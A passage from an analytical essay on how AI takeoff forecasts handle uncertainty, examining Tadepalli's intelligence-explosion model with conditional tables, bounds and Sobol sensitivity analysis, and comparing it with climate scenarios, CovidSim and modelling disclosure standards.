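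In Tadepalli's case, efficiency growth is the obvious input to hold fixed, because his four sources give values for it that differ by more than a factor of ten. For each source, the last column of the table gives the share of draws with an explosion if that source is exactly right and the other five inputs vary as before. Tadepalli reports only the combined result, so these shares are approximate recalculations.

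| If efficiency grows as estimated from | Yearly multiple | Efficiency return | Draws with an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of running open-weight models | 3.2 | 1.36 | 85% |
| Computing needed to pre-train language models | 2.7 | 1.15 | 66% |
| Computing needed for image recognition | 2.5 | 1.07 | 56% |
| Only the improvements that help small and large models equally | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0% |

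The single figure of 49% does not show this disagreement. In the top row, efficiency outgrows research labour at every value in the range, so only the capability condition can fail, while in the bottom row an explosion is impossible.

The rows differ partly because they measure different things. The price-based estimate is closest to what the model needs, but it comes from a small set of open models over a short period. The bottom row leaves out improvements whose gains grow with the size of the training run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that a handful of such improvements account for much of the measured progress. If they do, that is a reason to take the bottom row seriously when the stock of chips is fixed.

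A conditional table still depends on the modeller's judgment. The modeller decides which input to fix and at which values, and the last column still averages over the other five inputs. Fixing all six inputs at three values each would remove the averaging, but the table would have 729 rows, so the modeller has to choose a few conditions that readers disagree about and can hope to check.

### Bounds that tighten with assumptions

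A modeller can also limit the number of cases by starting with assumptions that almost everyone accepts and adding stronger ones in steps. Charles Manski recommends this for partially identified quantities. In the earlier survey example, the missing answers left a range of 40% to 60%. If we assume that nonrespondents are at least as likely to say yes as respondents, the lower limit rises to 50%. If we assume that they are exactly as likely, the only possible value is 50%.

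Each added assumption makes the answer more precise, but fewer people have reason to believe it. Manski calls this the law of decreasing credibility. A researcher who reports the answer after each assumption lets readers stop at the last assumption they accept.

A modeller can do the same with Tadepalli's inputs. An explosion requires the smaller of the two returns to exceed 1. Each row of the table below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The ranges for efficiency growth, time horizon growth and software's share of time horizon growth come from 95% intervals, which the calculation treats as firm limits.

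| Assumption added | Smaller of the two returns | What can be concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Every input lies within its range | 0.22 to 3.2 | Either condition can fail |
| σ is at least 0.5 | 0.37 to 3.2 | Either condition can fail |
| k is at least 1.31 | 0.37 to 3.2 | Only the efficiency condition can fail |
| Research labour grows at exactly 0.86 | 0.49 to 2.3 | Only the efficiency condition can fail |
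| Efficiency grows at exactly 1.17 | 1.36 | An explosion happens |

The ranges exclude many values but don't settle the outcome. The assumption about k doesn't narrow the interval, but it is useful because it means readers no longer have to argue about capability. It also depends on 15 long tasks, so some readers will want to stop before adding it. Only the last assumption settles the outcome, and it treats the price-based estimate as exact. That estimate has a 90% interval of 0.43 to 1.91, which would put the efficiency return anywhere between 0.50 and 2.2.

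Bounds of this kind don't account for how plausible the values inside a range are. The combination with every input at its least favourable value sets the limit, even if nobody believes in it. The bounds are therefore cautious, and often too wide to help with a decision.

The economist Edward Leamer proposed a related method for disagreements about equations. In his 1983 article *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, he complained that researchers try many regressions and publish the one they like. He asked them to report the highest and lowest estimates that a whole family of reasonable regressions can produce, a method that became known as extreme bounds analysis. His example was the effect of executions on murder rates in the United States. Executions could appear to reduce or increase murders depending on which other variables a researcher considered important, so he regarded the inference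 as too fragile to believe.

For a takeoff model, the family could be all the published ways to measure the efficiency return. Tadepalli's appendix lists several measures of research input besides his own. One adds computing for experiments, and another counts research and engineering staff across the whole sector, a number that grows by only 23% a year. Combining these measures with the four efficiency estimates gives twelve possible returns.

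| Efficiency estimate | Staff across the sector | Staff at leading companies | Staff and experimental computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of running models | 5.7 | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| Pre-training | 4.8 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Image recognition | 4.4 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Gains independent of scale | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The extreme bounds are 0.08 and 5.7, so the conclusion that efficiency passes the threshold is fragile by Leamer's standard. But the upper bound comes from a doubtful combination, progress at the frontier divided by the growth of a much broader workforce. Without the first column, the bounds are 0.08 and 1.36. Without the bottom row as well, they are 0.80 and 1.36.

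Soon after economists began to use the method, Xavier Sala-i-Martin objected in 1997 that hardly any result can pass the test, because one odd regression is enough to fail it. He preferred to look at the whole distribution of estimates, but that requires choosing weights for the regressions, which the bounds were meant to avoid. For the efficiency return, the table itself is probably the most informative thing to report. Even the narrowest of the three intervals includes 1, so readers can see that the result is fragile without relying on the doubtful cases.

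### Which input matters most?

A sensitivity analysis measures how strongly the result depends on each input. The simplest version changes one input and leaves the others at their central values. In Tadepalli's model, the efficiency condition fails if efficiency growth drops from 2.5-fold to below 2.4-fold a year. The capability condition is far more secure. It would hold until the doubling time for horizons rose from 131 days to about 15 months, and changing k or σ alone within its range would not make it fail.

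This last result is misleading. Lowering either k to 0.52 or σ to 0 cuts the capability return from 3.5 to 1.4, but lowering both cuts it to 0.5. Testing one input at a time cannot detect a failure that requires two inputs to be low, so modellers use methods that vary all the inputs at once.

The most widely used of these methods, which goes back to the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divides the variance of the result among the inputs. *Application of Quasi Monte Carlo and Global Sensitivity Analysis to Option Pricing* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of Sobol index. The main (or first-order) index measures what an input contributes by itself, and the total index adds what it contributes in combination with other inputs.

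Tadepalli codes each draw as 1 if it leads to an explosion and 0 if it doesn't. With a share of 49%, the variance is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. The main index of an input x is

S = 1 − (average variance once x is known) / (variance now)

If efficiency growth is in the slowest fifth of its distribution, practically no draws lead to an explosion, so almost no uncertainty remains about the outcome. In the fastest fifth, 85% of draws do, and the variance falls to about 0.13. On average, learning the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variance.

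| What one learns exactly | Share of the variance removed |
|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 45% |
| Research labour growth | 11% |
| k | 2% |
| σ | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 1% |
| Time horizon growth | 0% |
| All five inputs other than efficiency growth | 24% |

Efficiency growth and the other five inputs together account for 69%. The remaining 31% comes from interaction, meaning that some information is useful only in combination. For example, learning that research labour grows 2.4-fold a year narrows the forecast much more if we also know whether efficiency grows faster than that.

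When inputs interact, the importance of each can depend on the order in which we learn them. If we learned the other five inputs first, 76% of the variance would remain, all of it due to efficiency growth. So the importance of efficiency growth is 45% if we learn it first and 76% if we learn it last. *Which Hyperparameters Matter?* (2026) notes that Sobol indices give no unique split when inputs interact, and uses Shapley effects, which average over the possible orders. If we treat the other five inputs as a single block, that average is about 60% for efficiency growth.

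### How much do these results depend on the chosen ranges?

Tadepalli considers two findings more robust than the 49%: that efficiency growth is the largest source of uncertainty, and that the efficiency return is the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws. Neither requires a precise probability of an explosion. But both come from the same simulation as the 49%, with the same ranges and independent draws.

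Statisticians have studied this problem for Sobol indices. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, developed a way to measure how much the indices change when the input distributions are uncertain. A later article, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018), says the indices are useful only if they are robust to this uncertainty. The review *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) notes that changing the input distributions may change which input ranks first.

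The ranking of inputs in Tadepalli's model depends partly on how uncertain he is about each one. If we kept his median for efficiency growth but made the spread half as wide on a logarithmic scale, efficiency growth would account for only about 25% of the variance, and research labour growth, at about 28%, would become the most important input. An input can rank first simply because the modeller was more cautious about it than about the others. In this case, the wide range for efficiency growth has good support, because the sources disagree.

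The 80% has one real advantage over the 49%. Both returns are divided by g_R, so the growth of research labour cancels when we compare them. Efficiency is the lower return whenever

g_ν < k · s · g_h / (1−σ)

An error in g_R therefore can't affect the comparison, but errors in the other five inputs can. The next table shows the effect of changing one choice at a time. The first row has the published figures, and the other rows are approximate recalculations of the same model.

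| Change to the simulation | Draws with an explosion | Draws in which efficiency is the lower return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 80% |
| Equal weights for the four efficiency estimates | 37% | 86% |
| Each draw uses one of the four estimates and its own error range | 50% | 78% |
| Software's share of horizon growth depends on efficiency growth | 47% | 71% |
| σ fixed at 0.61 | 56% | 95% |
| σ fixed at 0 | 34% | 52% |

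Tadepalli combined his sources by averaging the four rates and then averaging their error ranges, so disagreement between the sources does not widen the distribution. The third row shows the results of drawing from one source at a time instead. This includes the disagreement but hardly changes either result.

Tadepalli calculated the software share from an estimate of algorithmic progress, 1.27 a year, but drew efficiency growth separately around 0.92, although the two rates partly measure the same thing. The fourth row uses one draw for both rates, so the software share and efficiency growth are no longer independent. The share of explosions barely changes, while the 80% drops to 71%.

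The largest changes come from σ. If work on one task can't make up at all for missing work on another (σ = 0), the two returns are almost equally likely to be the lower one. Whitfill and Wu's estimate with frontier experiments also suggests σ = 0 for research computing and labour, although Tadepalli points out that their kind of computing is not the kind in his model. At Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, efficiency is the lower return in 95% of draws. The 80% figure is largely an average over a range for σ that he took from other people's models.

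Yet σ has a main index of only 2%. The index measures how much of the uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome would disappear if σ were known, and moving the chance from 49% to 34% or 56% leaves that outcome almost as uncertain as before. Modellers often use Sobol indices to find unimportant inputs, which they then fix at a standard value. Fixing σ because of its low main index would move the headline figure by up to 15 percentage points. A total index would be a better guide, but Tadepalli published only main indices.

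The claim that efficiency is the likely bottleneck holds under reasonable changes to how the efficiency estimates are combined, but it is weaker if σ is low. It would therefore be more accurate to report it as conditional on σ than as one of the robust results.

### What is worth measuring?

Tadepalli concludes that better data on efficiency growth would do the most to settle whether an explosion is plausible. The conditional forecasts support this, since they range from 0% to 85% depending on which of his four estimates is right.

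New data on capability would help less. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If time horizons also grew twice as fast, the capability return would double. But the efficiency condition would still hold in only 56% of draws, so no more than 56% of draws could produce an explosion. The finding would matter more if the acceleration had also made AI cheaper to run.

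Learning an input can reduce a forecast's variance without improving a decision. Suppose the company from the previous section, which would lose $100 million if progress accelerated, treats the simulation's shares as probabilities. If the precaution costs $90 million, the company won't buy it even when efficiency growth is at its fastest, because the chance of an explosion is then only about 85%. Learning the growth rate would therefore be worth nothing to the company, even though it would remove 45% of the variance. If the precaution costs $50 million, the company would buy it only when efficiency growth is fast, so knowing the rate would be worth about $15 million on average.

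Modellers also have to measure the right quantity. A more precise figure for pre-training would not measure how quickly AI researchers become cheaper to run. Tadepalli's best estimate of running costs covers April 2024 to November 2025, whereas his figure for research labour goes back to late 2022. A large experiment could test whether computing can replace researchers. As a cheap substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both. The answers would only be opinions, but modellers currently use values from models of the general economy.

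### Will readers take the 49% for a probability?

Tadepalli writes that the 49% "is not the probability of an SIE" (software intelligence explosion). He adds that such noisy data could not support a precise probability even if the model were literally true. The warning is clear, but it appears in the middle of the results. In the abstract, he gives the 49% without it and concludes that an explosion is "plausible but uncertain". His institute, GovAI, reprints the abstract on its web page, so someone who reads only that page will not see the warning.

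In his conclusion, Tadepalli refers to "the likelihood of being in an SIE, 49% of draws", a few pages after warning against reading the number as a probability. This is understandable, because a percentage attached to an event looks like a probability, and a full description of what it measures is too long to repeat each time. But if the author makes this mistake, readers can't be expected to avoid it.

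Published commentary so far offers little evidence of how readers have understood Tadepalli's paper. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises the debate and covers several other economic arguments, but not his. It reduces the dispute to whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Tadepalli's main theoretical point, that an explosion has to meet two conditions, would have corrected that summary without any percentage.

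Readers would remember the warning more easily if the modeller reported the number with the assumption that changes it most. "Between 0% and 85%, depending on which estimate of efficiency growth is right" is still short, and unlike "49% of draws", readers can't mistake it for a single probability. Readers who want one number would have to decide how much they trust each of the four estimates. Tadepalli made that decision for them by giving half of the weight to the price-based estimate. With equal weights, the figure in his abstract would have been about 37%.

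## What happened when climate and epidemic modellers faced the same choice?

Climate modellers published results without probabilities in 2000, and readers soon supplied their own. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* presented 40 scenarios, from six modelling teams, of how much greenhouse gas people might emit by 2100, and called them "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence".

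The scenarios belong to four families. In A1, the economy grows very fast and population peaks in mid-century. In A2, regions develop separately and population keeps rising. B1 has the same population path as A1 but shifts to services and clean technology, while B2 relies on local solutions. The IPCC warned against judging these futures only by current trends, because the world of 2100 is as hard to imagine now as the world of 2000 was in 1900. Modellers also leave things out through lack of knowledge, and the IPCC considered the resulting uncertainty impossible to quantify even in principle.

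### The probabilities that readers supplied

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in the journal *Nature* in 2001 that users who got no probabilities from the experts would make up their own. Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, argued that risk is probability multiplied by consequences, so policymakers can't decide which risks are acceptable if they know only the consequences. He conceded that any probability of a future event is partly subjective, but he preferred the judgment of experts to that of people who know less.

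He also showed why emissions are hard to forecast. By definition,

CO2 emissions = population × (output / person) × (energy / output) × (CO2 / energy)

If each of the four factors turns out 20% higher than expected, emissions are about twice as high as expected (1.2^4 ≈ 2.07). But the factors affect each other. A richer country can spend more on saving energy and on cleaner power, so a simulation that draws the factors independently would produce some implausible combinations.

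Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied to Schneider in *Nature*. They argued that scientists can estimate probabilities for natural systems from repeated observations, whereas a society's future happens only once and depends on choices people have yet to make.

Schneider's prediction came true within months. In July 2001, Wigley and Raper, in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, tried to attach probabilities to the IPCC's projected range of 1.4 to 5.8°C of warming between 1990 and 2100. Because the IPCC had not named a most likely scenario, they assumed that all 35 scenarios they used were equally likely. They combined these with 25 values of climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2) and five values for each of three other inputs, for a total of 109,375 runs of a simple climate model.

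The top row of the table shows what a reader would get by treating every value in the IPCC's range as equally likely. The other rows are Wigley and Raper's results.

| Warming from 1990 to 2100 (°C) | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over the IPCC's range | 1.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Uniform distribution for climate sensitivity | 1.7 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Log-normal distribution for climate sensitivity | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
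| Log-normal, with the three other inputs also uncertain | 1.7 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The reader in the top row would put the chance of more than 4.87°C of warming at 21%, while Wigley and Raper put it at 5%. Extreme warming requires several inputs to be extreme at once, which a bare range does not show. This supports Schneider's view, because experts with a model can correct a mistake that most readers would make.

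The shape of the distribution for climate sensitivity made little difference to Wigley and Raper's warming forecast. Switching from uniform to log-normal lowered the chance of more than 3.18°C of warming from 50% to about 43%. Both shapes had the same 90% range, 1.5 to 4.5°C, and uncertainty about emissions contributed about as much to the result as uncertainty about sensitivity. For the returns to research effort r, by contrast, the choice of scale moved the chance that r exceeds 1 from 81% to 33%.

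The equal weights on the scenarios are harder to defend. The IPCC divided its four families into six groups, three of them within A1. Weighting the families equally gives A1 a probability of 25%, while weighting the groups equally gives it 50%. If individual scenarios are weighted equally, each family's probability depends on how many scenarios the modelling teams happened to write for it. Wigley and Raper themselves said the assumption of equal weights needed further investigation, partly because some high-emission scenarios left out likely policies against ozone pollution.

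Nakićenović returned to the argument with the decision researcher Robert Lempert and two others in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert et al., 2004). The four accepted probability distributions for many physical quantities, such as climate sensitivity, which researchers had estimated by comparing a simple model with temperature records going back to 1856. They found distributions for future emissions less convincing, because the social and economic causes of emissions can change over time and depend on each other.

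Lempert and colleagues also separated two uses of probability. One is to make a claim about the world, such as that climate sensitivity is more probably 2.5°C than 4.5°C. The other is to compare policies, for example by reporting that policy A beats policy B under any distribution that puts more weight on sensitivities above 3.5°C than below. Nobody has to believe a particular distribution to accept the second kind of statement. They worried that decision-makers would treat any published distribution as a true description of the odds, which they called "the fallacy of misplaced concreteness", after the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. Tadepalli warned against the same mistake when he wrote that 49% of draws was not the probability of an explosion.

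They admitted that their own approach, searching for the conditions in which a policy fails, also requires subjective choices about which models and ranges to test. So neither side claimed to avoid subjective judgment. The IPCC (2007) later described both positions without choosing between them, and noted that every method of assigning probabilities to emissions requires someone to weight the possible futures.

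### How a high scenario became "business as usual"

The IPCC drew on four new pathways for its next round of assessments. The highest, RCP8.5, is named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it reaches by 2100. Its developers presented it in 2011 as a scenario of comparatively high emissions, but many studies of climate damage used it, and scientists and journalists often called it "business as usual". Hausfather (2019) pointed out in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* that this label suggests RCP8.5 is the likely outcome if the world makes no concerted effort to cut emissions. Critics thought RCP8.5 assumed far too much growth in coal use.

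The label is easy to misread because RCP8.5 assumes no new climate policy. It is an unusually polluting version of a world without such policy, and no one had calculated its probability, but a reader who sees only one no-policy pathway will tend to assume it is typical.

Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one, and argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy. The climate scientist Michael Mann disagreed. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), he summarised their position as warming of about 3°C rather than 3 to 5°C, and complained that a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article had relied on an earlier piece by Hausfather to dismiss the need for rapid emissions cuts. Lempert and colleagues had expected something like this, since they thought decision-makers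 would find the probabilities that suited their existing priorities most credible. But a forecaster can't prevent such use by withholding probabilities, because people on the other side had already used the "business as usual" label.

Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was content to drop the phrase "business as usual" but did not think this would change much of substance. He is right about research on how the climate responds to strong heating, because the physics does not depend on how likely the emissions are. But whether a scenario is a stress test or an expected outcome makes a substantial difference to a city deciding how high to build a sea wall.

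Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the pathway itself in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They reported that it agreed with total historical emissions to within 1% and was also the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. The match with history is weak evidence about 2100, because pathways that start from the same point take decades to separate. Early measurements of AI time horizons are weak evidence about the shape of the curve for the same reason.

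The match up to mid-century is more informative, but it depends on which scenarios are compared, and the closest of them may still be a poor forecast. RCP8.5 has about 235 billion tonnes more CO2 by 2050 than the International Energy Agency's business-as-usual scenario, and the lower pathway RCP4.5 has about 386 billion tonnes less, so RCP8.5 is the closer of the two. But modellers had since produced a new set of scenarios, and two intermediate ones, SSP2-4.5 and SSP4-6.0, fit near-term emissions much better than the new equivalent of RCP8.5.

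Researchers did eventually estimate probabilities. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares the standard scenarios with simulations from four economic models that assign probabilities to emissions. It finds that the new equivalent of RCP8.5 is unlikely in the second half of the century. This result depends on the input distributions of those four models, so the objection of Grübler and Nakićenović still applies. But readers can learn from it not to expect the highest scenario, which they could not learn from the 40 equally valid scenarios of 2000.

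### Pindyck's charge against the economic models

Integrated assessment models link a simple climate model to a model of the economy. Governments have used them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one additional tonne of CO2. The MIT economist Robert Pindyck argued in articles from 2013 and 2017 that these models are close to useless for that purpose. He wrote that modellers choose important inputs more or less arbitrarily, and that the equations then make the results look informed and precise.

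One of these inputs is the discount rate, which converts future losses into present ones. $1 million of damage 100 years from now counts as about $226,000 today at a rate of 1.5% a year, but about $20,000 at 4%. Economists disagree about the right rate partly for ethical reasons, so better climate data won't settle the disagreement.

Another is the damage function, which sets how much output the economy loses at each level of warming. Suppose that 2.5°C of warming costs 1.5% of output. If losses grow with the square of the warming, the loss at 6°C is about 9% of output. If they grow with its fourth power, it is about 50%. The two curves agree at 2.5°C, and no one has observed a modern economy at 6°C. Takeoff modellers have the same problem with equations that fit the years when humans do the research equally well but diverge after automation.

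Modellers can run a Monte Carlo simulation over many values of such inputs. Pindyck argued that this doesn't help when the damage function itself is a guess, because a distribution over the parameters of an arbitrary equation is arbitrary too. He proposed asking experts directly about the probability and size of a catastrophe.

John Weyant, who has spent decades comparing such models at Stanford, answered in the same journal as Pindyck's 2017 article. He defended the models as a source of insight into how energy, the economy and the climate interact, and into how policies compare under stated assumptions. That is a good defence of conditional results but gives little support to a single official figure for the social cost of carbon. Pindyck's alternative also has a weakness, because experts who have never observed 6°C of warming must rely on some model of it, and a reader can't check that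 model for errors if it isn't written down.

### What a test of CovidSim found

Epidemic modellers faced the question under far greater time pressure. In March 2020, Imperial College London published *Report 9*, which used a program called CovidSim to forecast deaths from COVID-19 under different policies. The program simulates individual people who meet in households, schools, universities and workplaces. Its forecasts were important in turning the UK government towards suppressing the virus. The report gave a single prediction for each combination of policy and assumed transmission rate.

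Researchers working for the Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences, later tested how far those predictions depended on the inputs. They counted 940 parameters in the program, many of which had no role in simulating COVID-19. With help from the Imperial team, they tried 60 and kept the 19 that affected the results most. They gave each a uniform distribution, with limits from data or expert opinion, and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. In both, schools closed and social distancing began when weekly admissions to intensive care passed one threshold, and these measures ended when admissions fell below another.

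| | Stricter control | Looser control |
|---|---|---|
| People infected by each case at the outset | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly admissions that start and end the measures | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
| Relative spread of results compared with that of inputs | about 3 times | about 2 times |
| Variance due to the three most important inputs | about 50% | about 67% |
| Variance due to all 19 inputs taken singly | just under 80% | about 90% |

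Under stricter control, *Report 9* had predicted 8,700 deaths in total. The new runs averaged almost twice that, and a few gave five or six times as many. The published figure was near the lower edge of the band that contained 68% of the results, so using the standard value of every input gave a result below the middle of the distribution. Under looser control, a minister relying on a single run would have expected 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, while other reasonable inputs produced that number in less than 200.

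By the same Sobol method Tadepalli used, three inputs dominated the variance: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before people with symptoms isolated. The first mattered mostly in the early weeks. The other two depend on policy and behaviour, so more laboratory research on the virus would have done little to narrow their ranges.

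The third row of the table is an attempt to deal with arbitrary input ranges. For example, the researchers let the rate of household contacts vary by 20% from its standard value, but conceded that 15% would have been as reasonable. They therefore divided the relative spread of the results by the average relative spread of the inputs. At a ratio of 3, inputs that vary by 10% produce results that vary by 30%. The division makes the finding less dependent on the chosen ranges, but the ratio can still change with their width when a model's response is as uneven as CovidSim's.

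Even the wide distributions did not match what happened. Recorded deaths in the UK were well above the predictions under stricter control. Predictions under the looser scenario were closer but still fit poorly. In both scenarios, the simulated epidemic began too slowly, probably because the virus had been spreading for longer than *Report 9* assumed. The 19 distributions could not correct this error because it came from how the modellers had set up the scenario.

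The main message of *Report 9* was that the country would need several measures at once, and that doing nothing would be disastrous. Ministers needed this comparison between policies, which can hold even when every predicted total is wrong. *Report 9* had not claimed to predict the death count of the following months.

### Do ranges make readers trust a number less?

Forecasters sometimes leave out uncertainty for fear of losing their readers' trust. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether this fear is justified in five experiments on 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read about facts such as the extent of global warming or the level of immigration, presented as a number alone, a number with a numerical range, or a number with a statement in words that it was uncertain. Those told about the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in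 the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

Expressing probabilities in words causes other problems too. The IPCC uses fixed terms, such as "unlikely" for anything below one in three. In a 24-country study reported by David Budescu and colleagues in 2014, readers' interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments on negative terms like "unlikely", which direct attention to an event not happening. "A small probability" can describe the same chance while directing attention to the event itself.

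These results favour numerical ranges over vague warnings, but they apply only partly to takeoff forecasts. Readers can still recognise an immigration figure with a margin of error as a measurement. They may react differently to a 33% to 81% chance that r exceeds 1, because that range leaves open which outcome is more likely. They can also trust a range and still misread it, for instance by assuming that the middle is the most probable value.

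### How far the comparison holds

Climate modellers can leave emissions to scenarios and estimate the climate's response with physics they can test. When a volcano erupts, for example, its particles block sunlight, and researchers can check whether a model reproduces the cooling that follows. Even people who distrust expert forecasts of world economic output in 150 years may accept expert probabilities for the temperature a given path of emissions would cause.

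A takeoff modeller can make a similar division. Spending on chips and hiring of researchers are choices, so they can be set by scenario. The response of software progress to research effort corresponds to the climate's response to emissions. But neither an experiment nor a natural event like a volcanic eruption has tested that response in the conditions that matter, when AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Estimates of σ, which may decide the outcome, range from about zero to 2.58. Conditioning on spending and hiring therefore removes less of the uncertainty in a takeoff forecast than conditioning on emissions removes in a climate forecast.

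Epidemic modellers have a different advantage because epidemics recur. Earlier outbreaks provide rough values for many inputs, and within weeks of a new outbreak, modellers can compare the forecast with recorded deaths. Such a comparison revealed the error in CovidSim's starting conditions. A similar error in a takeoff model could go unnoticed until the takeoff began, when there might be little time to correct it.

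Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that human extinction caused by AI is too unlike any past event for forecasters to extrapolate its probability, and that no theory exists from which to deduce it. Takeoff models are somewhat better grounded, because they use measured growth rates and an equation that economists have applied to many industries. These support forecasts for the next year or two, while people still do much of the research. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies more strongly to the period after full automation, because forecasts of that period extend both the data and the equation far beyond the cases they came from.

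Readers came to treat RCP8.5 as "business as usual" although its developers had not called it likely, and they could easily come to treat a vivid takeoff scenario as the expected future in the same way. AI 2027 has a year in its name, although Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was already 2028 when the project appeared. It describes one possible future in detail, which is easier to remember than the distribution behind it. A modeller who publishes several scenarios should therefore say next to each one whether it is a central forecast, a stress test or an illustration.

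## What should a transparent takeoff model disclose?

Imperial College had released the CovidSim program, so outside researchers could test how far its predictions depended on its inputs. Takeoff modellers have no agreed rules on what to release, but modellers in other fields do.

### Standards from other fields

Gretchen Stevens and colleagues published the *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting* (GATHER) in 2016, after the World Health Organization convened a working group. GATHER is meant for estimates such as the number of deaths from a disease in a country that registers few deaths, where a model has to fill the gaps. Authors who follow its 18 items list their data sources, explain how they chose the final model from the candidates, state which kinds of uncertainty they left out, and tell readers how to get the code. If they are updating an earlier estimate,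 they also explain why it changed.

In 2021, Simon Pollett and colleagues published EPIFORGE 2020, a similar checklist for epidemic forecasts. Its 19 items cover whether forecasters made the forecast in advance or afterwards, how they tested it and how it compares with a simpler model. Forecasters should also summarise their uncertainty in non-technical language and put a dated version number on any results they publish as data.

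In a broader manifesto, *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (2020), Andrea Saltelli and 21 colleagues ask modellers to vary all the uncertain inputs and equations together, admit what they don't know and avoid adding detail for its own sake. One of their examples is a model of the planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The model had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, but the time water would take to seep down to the waste was uncertain by a factor of a thousand, so the rest of the detail hardly mattered.

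These standards need some changes for takeoff models. GATHER assumes that most inputs are data, whereas the most important input of a takeoff model may be a guess. EPIFORGE expects forecasters to measure their accuracy, which nobody can do for a takeoff that hasn't happened. A list for takeoff models therefore has to pay more attention to guesses and judgment. It could have seven items:

1. The source of each value: a measurement, another model, a survey of experts or the modeller's own guess.
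2. The reason for the shape and limits of each input distribution.
3. The equations the modeller considered, with the reasons for rejecting some of them.
4. Code that anyone can run and that produces the published numbers and graphs.
5. The inputs that decide the result, with the range of values tested.
6. The model's output, kept apart from the modeller's overall judgment.
7. A dated record of revisions, with the amount by which each change moved the forecast.

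### Where values and distributions come from

Tadepalli gives a source for every input, which lets readers check his choices. For example, his range for the growth of research labour runs from 0.64 to 1.15 a year. The central value of 0.86 comes from two staff counts, which grew at 0.85 and 0.88. The upper limit comes from a calculation that adds computing for experiments. Tadepalli set the lower limit without a measurement, placing it as far below the central value as the upper limit is above it on a logarithmic scale.

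If the range started at 0.85 instead, the efficiency condition for an explosion would hold in about 43% of draws rather than 56%, so no more than about 43% of draws could produce an explosion. A critic could also argue for a lower limit, because staff across the whole sector grew more slowly. Tadepalli's documentation doesn't settle which limit is right, but without it readers would not know that the choice is open to dispute.

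Kwa's note for METR is less detailed and doesn't explain why all the uncertain inputs have triangular distributions. But Kwa does report that David Rein, another METR researcher, would start the range for 1/v, the slowness of automation, at 2.1 instead of 1.5. Rein's range raises the middle value from 2.85 to 3.15, so AI would need about 23 times more effective compute, instead of 17 times, to go from automating 50% of research tasks to 73%. Reporting a disagreement like this takes one line and gives readers an alternative value to try.

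The original AI 2027 model had no distribution for two inputs, the starting horizon and the 10% by which each doubling time was shorter than the last in the superexponential case. titotal found no explanation for the 10%, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gave the explanation in December 2025. Lifland wrote that the team had not spent much time comparing functions and had used a simple one. For the next model, he gave the figures behind his intuitive estimates. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied that each doubling is 7% easier than the last, while comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied 30%. He also explained why he kept a single rate of 8%. Readers can therefore see that his intuitions did not fit the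 curve he chose, and can judge his reasons for choosing it.

### When text, code and graph disagree

AI 2027's website graphed the time horizons of past AI systems, with a curve rising steeply towards March 2027, when the scenario's superhuman coder arrives. titotal could not reproduce the curve. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the program used 10%. The graph left out the two oldest systems and showed the newest with a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15. The published code did not draw the curve, and Lifland confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model.

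While preparing its reply, the AI Futures Project found another error. The team meant to draw a simplified curve where each doubling of the horizon was 15% easier than the last, with the higher percentage roughly standing in for AI's help with research. The program instead made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier. A 16-minute horizon doubles at 32 minutes, but its logarithm doubles only at 256 minutes. The published curve therefore lay at the edge of the model's runs, with longer horizons in 2025 but a similar value by early 2027.

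This mattered because members of the team used the curve to judge new evidence. When OpenAI released new models in 2025, Scott Alexander, who wrote most of the scenario's text, said that their horizons matched the faster curve the team had predicted. Kokotajlo also said the data were consistent with the prediction, but that it was far too early to tell. titotal objected that the model had not produced this curve, so a good fit to the curve was no evidence for the model.

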